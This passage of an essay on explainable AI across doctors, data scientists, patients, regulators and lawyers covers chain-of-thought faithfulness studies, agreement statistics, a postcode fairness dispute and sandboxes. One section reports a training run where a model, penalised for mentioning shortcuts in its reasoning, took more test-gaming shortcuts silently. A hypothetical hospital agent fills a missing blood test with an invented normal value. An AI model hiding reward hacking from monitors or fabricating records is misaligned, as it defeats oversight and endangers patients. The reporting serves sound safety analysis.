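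*XALIGN* (2026) recommends treating disagreement between explanations as information about the model. In the inhaler example, the team would learn from the contradiction that two inputs overlap. A data scientist who showed only a favourite chart would hide this. The team would still need to find out which input the model uses. *Explainability in Focus*, a report edited by Stumpf, Teso and Daly from a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl, suggests changing the part that an explanation identifies and checking whether the prediction changes too. The data scientist could change the inhaler entry to "no" in front of everyone, and nobody would need to understand SHAP to see that the prediction stayed the same.

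### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A doctor, a patient and a data scientist can all read this text without learning what a baseline or a log-odds score is, which makes it appealing as a shared explanation. But they can understand every sentence and still misunderstand how the model used the text.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this with school-level maths problems and two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. They removed one sentence from a model's reasoning, kept the others, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates, across 50 questions.

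In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The source of that sentence was an earlier remark, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", without which the model would have continued differently. Another earlier sentence seems the more obvious source because it gives the same distance.

Participants got 29% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did those who spent longer on a question.

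At least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the 50 questions, far more often than chance would produce. The shared answer was right on only 40% of those 25, though it was still a better guide than one person's guess. On Qwen-3's texts, participants averaged 21% correct, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the texts misled them.

The participants never discussed their answers, so the study did not test group reasoning. The task was also very demanding. Removing a sentence can change how a model continues without changing its final answer, and a reader may not care why the model repeated the length of a sprint. The results show that a fluent text can give many readers the same wrong idea of what led to what, but they don't show that people would miss an openly stated plan to cheat.

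Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which its penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the run to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

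Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

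If those signs are a fair measure of the shortcuts themselves, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80, but the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it was improving when it was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. But leaving the reasoning alone doesn't make it complete, since the model failed to mention about one shortcut in nine even at the start. Adding readers of different backgrounds would not help either if they all read the same text, so someone has to check the solutions.

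Some researchers don't expect an explanation to describe what the model did. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI described explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, even if the model may have reached it another way. This approach works well when people can check the argument independently, as with a mathematical proof. For the pneumonia model, it has the same weakness as Explanatory AI, because a reasonable argument can hide the minus sign.

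### Systems that act in many steps

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often using other software. Its records are much longer than an answer to a maths problem. A record of 10 steps contains 45 pairs in which the earlier step might have influenced the later one, and a record of 200 steps contains 19,900. People will mostly read a summary, which the agent may have written itself.

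In a hypothetical case, a hospital agent collects a patient's records, fills in gaps, runs the pneumonia model and drafts a discharge letter. At step 4, it finds no result for a blood test and enters a normal value. By step 30, it has written in the letter that the test was normal. The doctor finds the letter sensible, the data scientist confirms that the model calculated the risk correctly from its inputs, and the patient is relieved. Each has checked a different part of the record, and nobody has noticed that the hospital never did the test.

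A SHAP chart would not reveal the problem, because it shows only how the pneumonia model used the value. The chart could describe the model accurately even if the account of the patient was false.

A log of the agent's actions would be more useful, especially if separate software recorded it. It would show that the agent had looked for a result and found none, but not which steps mattered. To find out whether the invented value affected the decision, the team would have to repeat the task from step 4 with a different value, much as Levy and colleagues did when they removed a sentence.

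This is harder with an agent. Levy and colleagues made the models deterministic, so that only the missing sentence could change the result, and the models' texts had no effect on the outside world. An agent may take different steps each time, so the team would need several runs with each blood test value to separate the test's effect from chance. It would also need a safe copy of the hospital's systems, because restarting the agent wouldn't undo actions such as giving away a bed or sending a letter.

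### Agreement, accuracy and decisions

Asking people whether they understand an explanation won't reveal a mistake they all share. Stumpf and colleagues therefore recommend measuring perceived understanding, which people report themselves, separately from actual understanding, which a researcher tests. Studies of groups need to measure at least how far members agree, how accurately each person understands the model, and how good their joint decision is.

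Suppose a doctor and a data scientist study an explanation of the pneumonia model. They then see 20 new patients and privately predict whether the model will class each one as high or low risk. They give the same answer for 18 patients, and each person predicts high risk for 10.

A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

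The observed agreement is 18/20, or 0.9. Two people who each answer "high" half the time would agree on half the cases by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which researchers usually regard as strong agreement.

But each of them is right about the model on only 11 patients. The 20 cases must then divide up as follows:

| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both right | 10 |
| Both wrong | 8 |
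| Only the doctor right | 1 |
| Only the data scientist right | 1 |

Someone tossing a coin would get at least 11 right about 41% of the time, so there is little evidence that either of them understands the model. Discussion is unlikely to help much, because people tend to discuss the cases they disagree about. Even if they settled both disagreements correctly, they would reach only 12 out of 20, and they would have no obvious reason to reconsider the eight cases they both got wrong.

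Another pair might each get 15 of the 20 patients right but never make a mistake on the same patient, so they agree on only ten. If each predicts high risk ten times, their kappa is zero, yet for every patient at least one of them is right. A good discussion could lead them to the right answers. A researcher who measured only agreement would still rate the pair with the shared misunderstanding higher.

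The test should also include patients for whom the model's predictions differ from what a doctor would expect, such as those with asthma. Otherwise, a doctor could get every prediction right from medical common sense, without looking at the explanation. The test could include questions about how the prediction would change if a particular entry changed. In the inhaler example, these would reveal anyone who had misread the conditional chart. A real test would need more than twenty patients.

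People can correctly predict what a model will do and still make a bad decision. The doctor and the data scientist might both predict that the model will recommend sending the patient with asthma home, and then follow that recommendation. They would get perfect scores for agreement and accuracy, but their decision would be dangerous. Another doctor might misread the chart completely and still admit the patient for sound clinical reasons. Researchers therefore have to judge the joint decision by what was right for the patient, not by what the model recommended.

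They should also collect private answers before and after any discussion. Otherwise, they can't tell who changed their mind from who gave in, and a joint vote can hide disagreement, as it did in one of Schmude and colleagues' groups of job-seekers.

### Measures for explanations that pass between groups

*AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* proposes judging explanations by interpretive alignment, translational load and contestability. All three are useful, but each could mislead if a researcher measured it in the most obvious way.

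If interpretive alignment means people interpret an explanation the same way, the pair with a kappa of 0.8 would score highly. The measure therefore needs a test of accuracy alongside it. It should also allow for harmless differences in understanding, since a patient can grasp the assumptions behind the 14% without understanding log-odds.

Translational load seems to mean the work of conveying meaning from one group to another. A researcher could measure it by counting the minutes, questions or rewordings it takes before the listener can pass a short test. The IBM consultant's days of work on three slides would count as a high load. Without the test, a low load could mean that the listener gave up and stopped asking questions.

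Contestability, the possibility of challenging a result, is the easiest of the three to check against facts. Researchers could give volunteers a fictional medical history and a hospital record with one false entry, such as asthma. They could then count how many volunteers find the error, how many report it to someone who can correct it, and how often the recommendation changes. Counting each step separately matters because a clear explanation helps volunteers find the error but may not make the recommendation any more likely to change.

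### From testing individuals to testing teams

The participants at Dagstuhl had good reason to look for experiments that others could reuse. In one of the talks, Timo Speith reported that 160 publications had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI. Studies that measure different things under similar names are hard to compare. The seminar's report defines a smaller set of criteria and sketches three experiments:

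| Task | Participants | Comparison | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a model that classifies tumours or skin lesions | Medical experts | No explanation, or one of several types | Accuracy of the experts, and of the model after retraining |
| Judge whether a hiring system is fair | Applicants, managers, job-centre staff and watchdogs such as unions | Six interface designs | Understanding, trust and perceived fairness |
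| Choose who gets a free intensive-care bed | Nurses or other health workers | Recommendation alone, or with one of two types of explanation | Correct choices, and whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice |

The comparison with no explanation is a strength because, as Stumpf and colleagues note, a model's improvement after people have seen explanations doesn't show that the explanations helped. The EXMOS experiment lacked such a comparison.

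The intensive-care design also separates useful reliance from blind trust, which an average accuracy score would not do. Participants choose a patient by themselves, see the AI's ranking, and may then change their choice. The AI is right in 80% of cases. A nurse who switches to the AI's choice benefits from the advice when it is right, but has relied on it too much when it is wrong.

Some details need more work. The tumour experiment would use 20 images and have the model misclassify only three, because more mistakes might destroy participants' trust. But with so few mistakes, one lucky guess would make an expert seem much better at catching errors. The hiring experiment might have volunteers play applicants. This would make participants easier to recruit, but volunteers may lack the knowledge or fears of someone who really needs a job.

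All three designs test individuals, even when people with different roles take part. A direct test of the claim about collaboration would randomly assign mixed teams to work with or without explanations and measure what the teams decide. The CellSync study had mixed pairs, and Schmude and colleagues studied groups, but neither included people who worked without explanations. Nava Tintarev's talk at Dagstuhl covered experiments on software that makes recommendations to groups and explains them, but those experiments are mainly about how to combine people's preferences, not their expertise.

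A trial could adapt the intensive-care task for teams of a doctor, a data scientist and a patient. Some teams would get only the model's predictions, others would also get faithful explanations, and the rest would also get plausible but false ones. The model would contain a fault like the asthma score. Each person would privately predict the model's output before and after the team's discussion, and the team would decide whom to admit and what, if anything, to change in the model.

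The teams with false explanations are the most important addition. If they agreed as readily and felt as confident as the teams with faithful ones, neither agreement nor confidence would be evidence of understanding. The trial would have to use past cases so that no patient's care depended on a false chart, and researchers would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards.

Such a trial would be expensive. Sixty teams would require 180 people, including 60 doctors, but produce only 60 independent results, because members of a team influence one another. With 20 teams in each condition, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more between two conditions, which is a large effect. To detect a difference half that size, they would need about four times as many teams.

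## Who translates, who decides and who does the extra work

A team can understand its model perfectly and still get stuck. Someone has to explain a data scientist's work to a doctor, and the doctor's objections to the data scientist, usually on top of their own job. Someone also has to decide what happens when the two disagree.

### Two projects in speech therapy

Speech-language pathologists diagnose and treat problems with speech and communication. In *Why Interdisciplinary Teams Fail*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2024) studied two US projects in which these clinicians worked with AI researchers on tools for remote assessment and treatment. They interviewed six clinical and seven technical experts. The teams held all their meetings on Zoom.

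Both groups worked from the same recordings but categorised them differently. The clinicians coded patients' speech and behaviour according to professional guidelines to plan treatment. The AI researchers needed categories that a model could learn, and their broader labels could omit distinctions that mattered in the clinic. One clinician added that the subjective part of the notes is hard for anyone who was not in the session to understand.

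Asking for clarification did not always help, because experts tended to explain one technical term using others. A word such as "model" can also mean different things to the two groups, just as "risk" can mean different things to a doctor and a data scientist.

Looking at the data together helped. One AI researcher filled in part of a spreadsheet and sent it to the clinicians as a sample for the rest. Another went back to the audio and video because the transcripts did not always show who was speaking when people talked over one another. If the team disagreed about a category, they could look at a specific clip and see where their interpretations differed.

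Yao and colleagues recommend human brokers for the gaps that remained. These are people who know enough about both fields to translate between them. A good broker knows what each side is unlikely to know, notices misunderstandings early and rephrases things in ordinary language. If the broker put a clinician's words into engineers' jargon, the clinician could no longer check the translation.

The evidence about brokers is weaker than this description suggests. Yao and colleagues list every interviewee as either a clinician or an AI expert, and none as a broker. They illustrate brokers' skills with technical experts' accounts of their own efforts to communicate. Five of the 13 interviewees also had less than a year's experience, which may explain some of the gaps.

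A better explanation of the model would not have solved many of these problems. Suppose the clinicians distinguish parents who repeat a question to their child from parents who answer for the child, and the AI researchers merge the two into "parent speaks". A perfectly faithful chart would show how much "parent speaks" affects the model's output, but it could not show the clinicians' distinction, because the model never had it. A chart also could not settle who cleans the data or who has the final say over a label. Yao and colleagues also point out that an institution's rules on labelling patients, which protect it legally, might conflict with what the model needs.

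### Three ways to organise translation

Data scientists can do the translating themselves. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, interviewed 21 practitioners at 14 organisations, mostly designers and engineers, about how they work together. In conventional software development, designers write a specification, engineers build it, and each group hides the details of its work from the other. This works badly for AI because a designer can't plan a screen for uncertain predictions without knowing how the model fails.

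Successful teams therefore deliberately share some details that would normally stay hidden from other groups. Subramonyam and colleagues call the improvised documents that do this "leaky abstractions". One data scientist listed a model's rules in a spreadsheet so that domain experts could flag and annotate them. Another wrote out a model's equations for a designer and explained how the weights were set. These documents resemble the artefacts Lee saw museum staff use to negotiate their plans. The difference, according to Subramonyam and colleagues, is that software teams already have settled boundaries, and a leaky abstraction crosses one for a particular task without redrawing it.

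This arrangement puts the expert in direct contact with the person who can change the model. But it depends on data scientists having the time and willingness to do it, and organisations often give designers and engineers separate managers and different incentives. One engineer said that designers complain about joining too late but are busy when someone invites them early. The data scientist also chooses what to leave out. One participant in the speech projects avoided technical terms with clinicians because they sound "overwhelming". This is considerate, but clinicians can't object to a decision such as merging two categories if nobody tells them about it.

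A second option is a trained intermediary, whom Paterakis and colleagues call a "data analyst". This person understands machine learning and justifies a model's results to domain experts. If a doctor asks whether the model is good, the analyst might ask whether it has merely memorised its training data, how uncertain it is and whether it is fair. The doctor then has one person to go to, and the data scientist can do other work.

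The hospital has to pay for the broker, and Yao and colleagues warn that people with the right knowledge are scarce, so a project can stall when its broker is away. Information can also be lost when it passes through a broker. In the pneumonia project, the question that mattered was why asthma had a minus sign, and that isn't one of the analyst's three questions. The analysts in Paterakis and colleagues' paper also aren't interested in improving the system, so they would still have to pass the doctor's objection on to a data scientist.

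Paterakis and colleagues also suggest that language models could take over the analyst's work of explaining. That would ease the shortage, but a data scientist learns nothing from a doctor's question to a chatbot unless someone reads the conversation. The researchers did not test either version of the role.

The groups can also learn enough about each other's work to talk directly. For *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) spent four days at a research institute where an in-house team builds AI software for scientists, and interviewed five scientists, four developers and the AI team's leader. In one project, chemists and developers met every week. One scientist recalled that they seemed to be "speaking different languages" and that the meetings made little progress. At first, they needed someone with both backgrounds to translate, but after about three months they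 could communicate much better.

The project therefore used an intermediary to get started and then relied less on one. If three chemists and three developers had met for an hour a week, they would have spent about 78 working hours in total on those three months of meetings. That is little time for a project that lasts years, especially as they were also developing the software. But if half the team leaves, the newcomers have to start from the beginning.

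| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists translate | Objections reach the person who can act on them | Data scientists' time, and their control over what others see |
| An intermediary translates | Each group can keep to its own work | A salary, dependence on one person, and details lost on the way |
| The groups learn from each other | People can ask follow-up questions and check the answers | Months of regular meetings, and a fresh start when people leave |

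Most hospital projects could sensibly start with an intermediary, put doctors and data scientists in the same meetings from the first week, and expect the intermediary to have less to do after a few months. No study has directly compared the three arrangements. Simkute's evidence for mutual learning comes mainly from two scientists whose projects required them to work with the developers, and they may have been keener than most from the start.

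None of this works for a patient who has just arrived with pneumonia and can't spend three months learning about log-odds. Patients who join a project for longer can learn, but as they do, they become less like a frightened new patient. A team needs both new and experienced patients, and someone on the ward still has to explain the AI's recommendation.

### Who does the extra work

At Simkute's institute, the AI developers and the scientists each thought they were doing more than their share. One developer complained that the AI team had to learn biology while scientists never had to learn computing. The scientists replied that they already had to be experts in several things and could not also become programmers.

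When Simkute asked the five scientists to demonstrate the software, three could not open it. The developers had installed it in advance for the training workshops, so nobody had practised installing it. One scientist had hundreds of datasets waiting and thought that a day or two with someone who knew the software would have solved the problem.

The AI team's leader said the software was hard to use partly on purpose, to keep out people who did not understand it well enough to use it safely. The worry is reasonable, but the policy saves the developers time and makes more work for the scientists. It also favours people who can use a command line (typing instructions instead of clicking), a skill that has little to do with recognising a bad result.

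People outside the development team may get even less in return. An engineer told Subramonyam and colleagues about customers who hesitated when asked to label data, partly because they weren't sure how the company would use the information and the work did not count towards their own goals. A doctor who checks a model's scores after a shift is in a similar position. A patient representative may lose a day's pay to attend a meeting where everyone else is on a salary.

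A project can make this extra work visible by putting it in the budget. If twelve doctors each spend two hours a month on the model, that is 288 hours a year, and the hospital has to take those hours from something else. If it doesn't free up that time, the doctors with the most patients will drop out first, and they may know the most about where the model goes wrong.

### A dispute over one input

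Good translation can also reveal that people disagree. Suppose the pneumonia model uses postcodes, and one postcode covers a poor district where many people have no family doctor. They tend to come to hospital early, with mild illness, so the model has learned to predict a lower risk for people from that district.

A doctor says this is wrong, because someone from the district who has waited a week is as ill as anyone else. The data scientist tests a version without postcodes and finds that it is less accurate. A patient from the district objects to being judged by the neighbours. The invented figures below cover 100 past patients who died, and both versions recommend the same total number of admissions:

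| Where they lived | Deaths | Admitted by the model with postcodes | Admitted by the model without postcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The district | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Elsewhere | 80 | 73 | 66 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 82 |

The data scientist is right that the model finds more of these patients with postcodes, 85 instead of 82, but the doctor is also right that it overlooks seriously ill people from the district. With postcodes, it finds 60% of the patients from the district who died and 91% of those from elsewhere, compared with 80% and about 83% without postcodes. The patient's objection doesn't depend on these figures, since a person can reject this use of an address even if it makes the model more accurate.

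Everyone could agree on this table and still disagree about what to do. Removing postcodes would find four more patients in the district and seven fewer elsewhere, and neither medicine nor statistics can settle whether that is acceptable. The team should first look for a better input, such as the number of days since the patient fell ill, which might satisfy everyone. If there isn't one, the outcome may depend on who has the right to decide:

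| Who decides | Likely outcome | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The data scientist | Postcodes stay, because the total is higher | The objections, the results for each district and the reasons for rejecting the objections |
| The doctors | Postcodes go | The medical reason, any dissent and a date for checking whether the reason was sound |
| The hospital's managers | Depends on cost and legal risk | Who advised what, and which costs the managers considered |
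| A committee that includes patients | Depends on its members and voting rule | Each member's private view before the discussion, the vote and any dissent |
| Patients, through a veto | Postcodes go | The reason for the veto, and what the patients knew about the effect on others |
| A regulator or court | Depends on the law | The exact version of the model, all the test results and the hospital's reasons |

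It would make sense to divide the decision, with the data scientist having the final say on whether the figures are correct and the doctors on whether the medical explanation is sound. A committee that includes several patients, some of them from the district, could then decide whether to accept the trade-off. The hospital should write this division down before a dispute begins, because otherwise whoever can edit the code may end up making the decision.

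It also needs a rule for what happens until the committee decides. If the committee meets every three months and postcodes stay in the model until then, people who prefer the current version benefit from delay. The rule could require a doctor to review every patient from the district whom the model recommends sending home. A patient in hospital tonight cannot wait for the committee, so the doctor on duty must be free to overrule the recommendation.

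### Developers and regulators in a sandbox

Developers and regulators have less freedom to divide decisions between them, because the law gives the regulator authority. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where a company can develop and test an AI system under a national authority's supervision. The developer may not know which tests the law requires, and officials may not know how to interpret the results. For example, 99% accuracy might be acceptable for a security camera but not for a car that has to detect pedestrians.

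In *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for examining a system together. They designed it as a boundary negotiating artefact in Lee's sense. It has a catalogue of tests and checklists, software to run the tests, a dashboard where everyone can see the results and comment, and a report generator.

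Landa-Oregi and colleagues developed the tool in three rounds. They first presented the idea informally to ten people at a technology conference, and only the technical ones really understood it. They then showed a working version to 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop that included regulators. According to the feedback, the tool still concentrated on technical testing, which some lower-risk systems don't need, and some users could not work out how to classify their own systems. The third version added a form for describing a system and checklists for simpler cases. They presented this version to about 70 people and report that both technical and non-technical users liked it.

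The proposed process creates a record at each stage. A system card describes the system's purpose, its users and how people oversee it. Tamper-proof logs list the tests, and a final report sets out the results, including failures. The company shares the report. The authority evaluates it and issues proof that the company took part.

These records would help in the postcode dispute, but they would not be enough. The logs would show the totals of 85 and 82, but they would show the difference between districts only if someone had chosen to test for it. In the proposed process, a technical expert sets up the environment and the tests. People who live in the district have the strongest reason to ask for that test, but the tool serves only companies, technical experts and authorities.

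Nobody has yet used the tool in a working sandbox. People at a conference can tell designers whether a screen makes sense, but they have nothing to lose if the regulator interprets a result differently from them. A real test would need a company that wants to launch its product and an official who thinks the results are too weak.

### Lawyers as intermediaries

If the patient from the district goes home and becomes seriously ill, the next person to ask for an explanation may be a lawyer. Mansi and Riedl (2024) argue in *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* that lawyers affect people's ability to challenge AI systems. They help write the rules that shape a system before anyone uses it, and they represent people after something has gone wrong.

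A data analyst who translates is supposed to help both sides understand each other, while a lawyer uses the evidence to build a case for one of them. The patient's lawyer might argue that the doctor relied on the model carelessly, and the doctor's lawyer might argue that the doctor used it with professional care. Having a translator on their side helps patients, who otherwise depend on the hospital to explain its own decision. A lawyer also knows the procedures for forcing an institution to respond.

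But lawyers have translation problems too. Mansi and Riedl cite a study in which lawyers expected an explainable AI tool to support its conclusions with citations and relevant facts, which many systems cannot do. The word "interpretable" can also cause confusion. Some legal scholars use it for models that people can read directly, and call a model "explainable" if a separate method has to explain it afterwards. Some computer scientists call the second kind "interpretable". If a contract requires an "interpretable" model, the lawyer who wrote it could therefore expect a short list of rules, while the engineer could think a neural network with a SHAP chart is enough.

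Mansi and Riedl recommend that lawyers and developers design systems together. They warn that law schools train students to spot legal problems in the details of a case, so lawyers who see a prototype may fixate on its screens and overlook how people will use it. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not try out the method.

Involving lawyers could also make people more guarded. The record of the postcode dispute would give the patient valuable evidence that a doctor had objected, and when. A hospital that fears a lawsuit may therefore prefer vague minutes. Records of dissent will be more reliable if a rule requires them than if the hospital can decide case by case whether to keep them.

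### Consent without influence

An organisation can explain a system well to people who have no say in it. If the explanation reassures them, they may stop objecting, and the organisation can say it consulted them. Critics can argue that better explanations make this problem worse, because more people consent without gaining more influence.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* points out that designing an explanation also involves deciding how to distribute accountability. But its own scheme shows how hard it is to avoid a technocratic view. In it, developers want explanations to improve a model, while patients and customers want to understand decisions, contest them or build trust in them. The scheme also rates patients' domain knowledge as low. The patient who knows that the hospital recorded asthma by mistake doesn't fit this description, and neither does the patient who wants postcodes removed for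 everyone.

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions to give workers influence over the computer systems their employers were introducing. Its supporters can agree that explaining a finished system often achieves little. They respond by involving people while the choices are still open, and by explaining those choices so that people can use their influence well. For example, a patient on the postcode committee who had seen only the totals of 85 and 82 could easily vote against their own district.

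Mansi and Riedl give an example from outside AI. When the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, revised its trademark policy, it worked with researchers on graphics that showed in plain language how the current and proposed rules differed. The graphics linked to the legal text. Wikipedia's community could compare the two versions and comment on a specific proposal. Mansi and Riedl do not report what the comments changed.

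Successful teams in Subramonyam and colleagues' study also put off detailed specifications until designers and engineers had tried out early versions together. But one designer found that nobody had invited the design team to the session where domain experts labelled the training data, so the designers invited themselves. Patients can't invite themselves, because they don't work in the building and may not know the session is taking place.

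The reply works only if participation can change something. If a hospital chooses agreeable patients for its committee, sets the agenda and ignores the result, the committee gives patients no more influence than a leaflet would. To guard against this, the hospital could state at the start which decisions are still open, and later publish what the patients asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest. If two years of meetings led to no changes, the critics would have a strong case, even if every patient had found the explanations clear.
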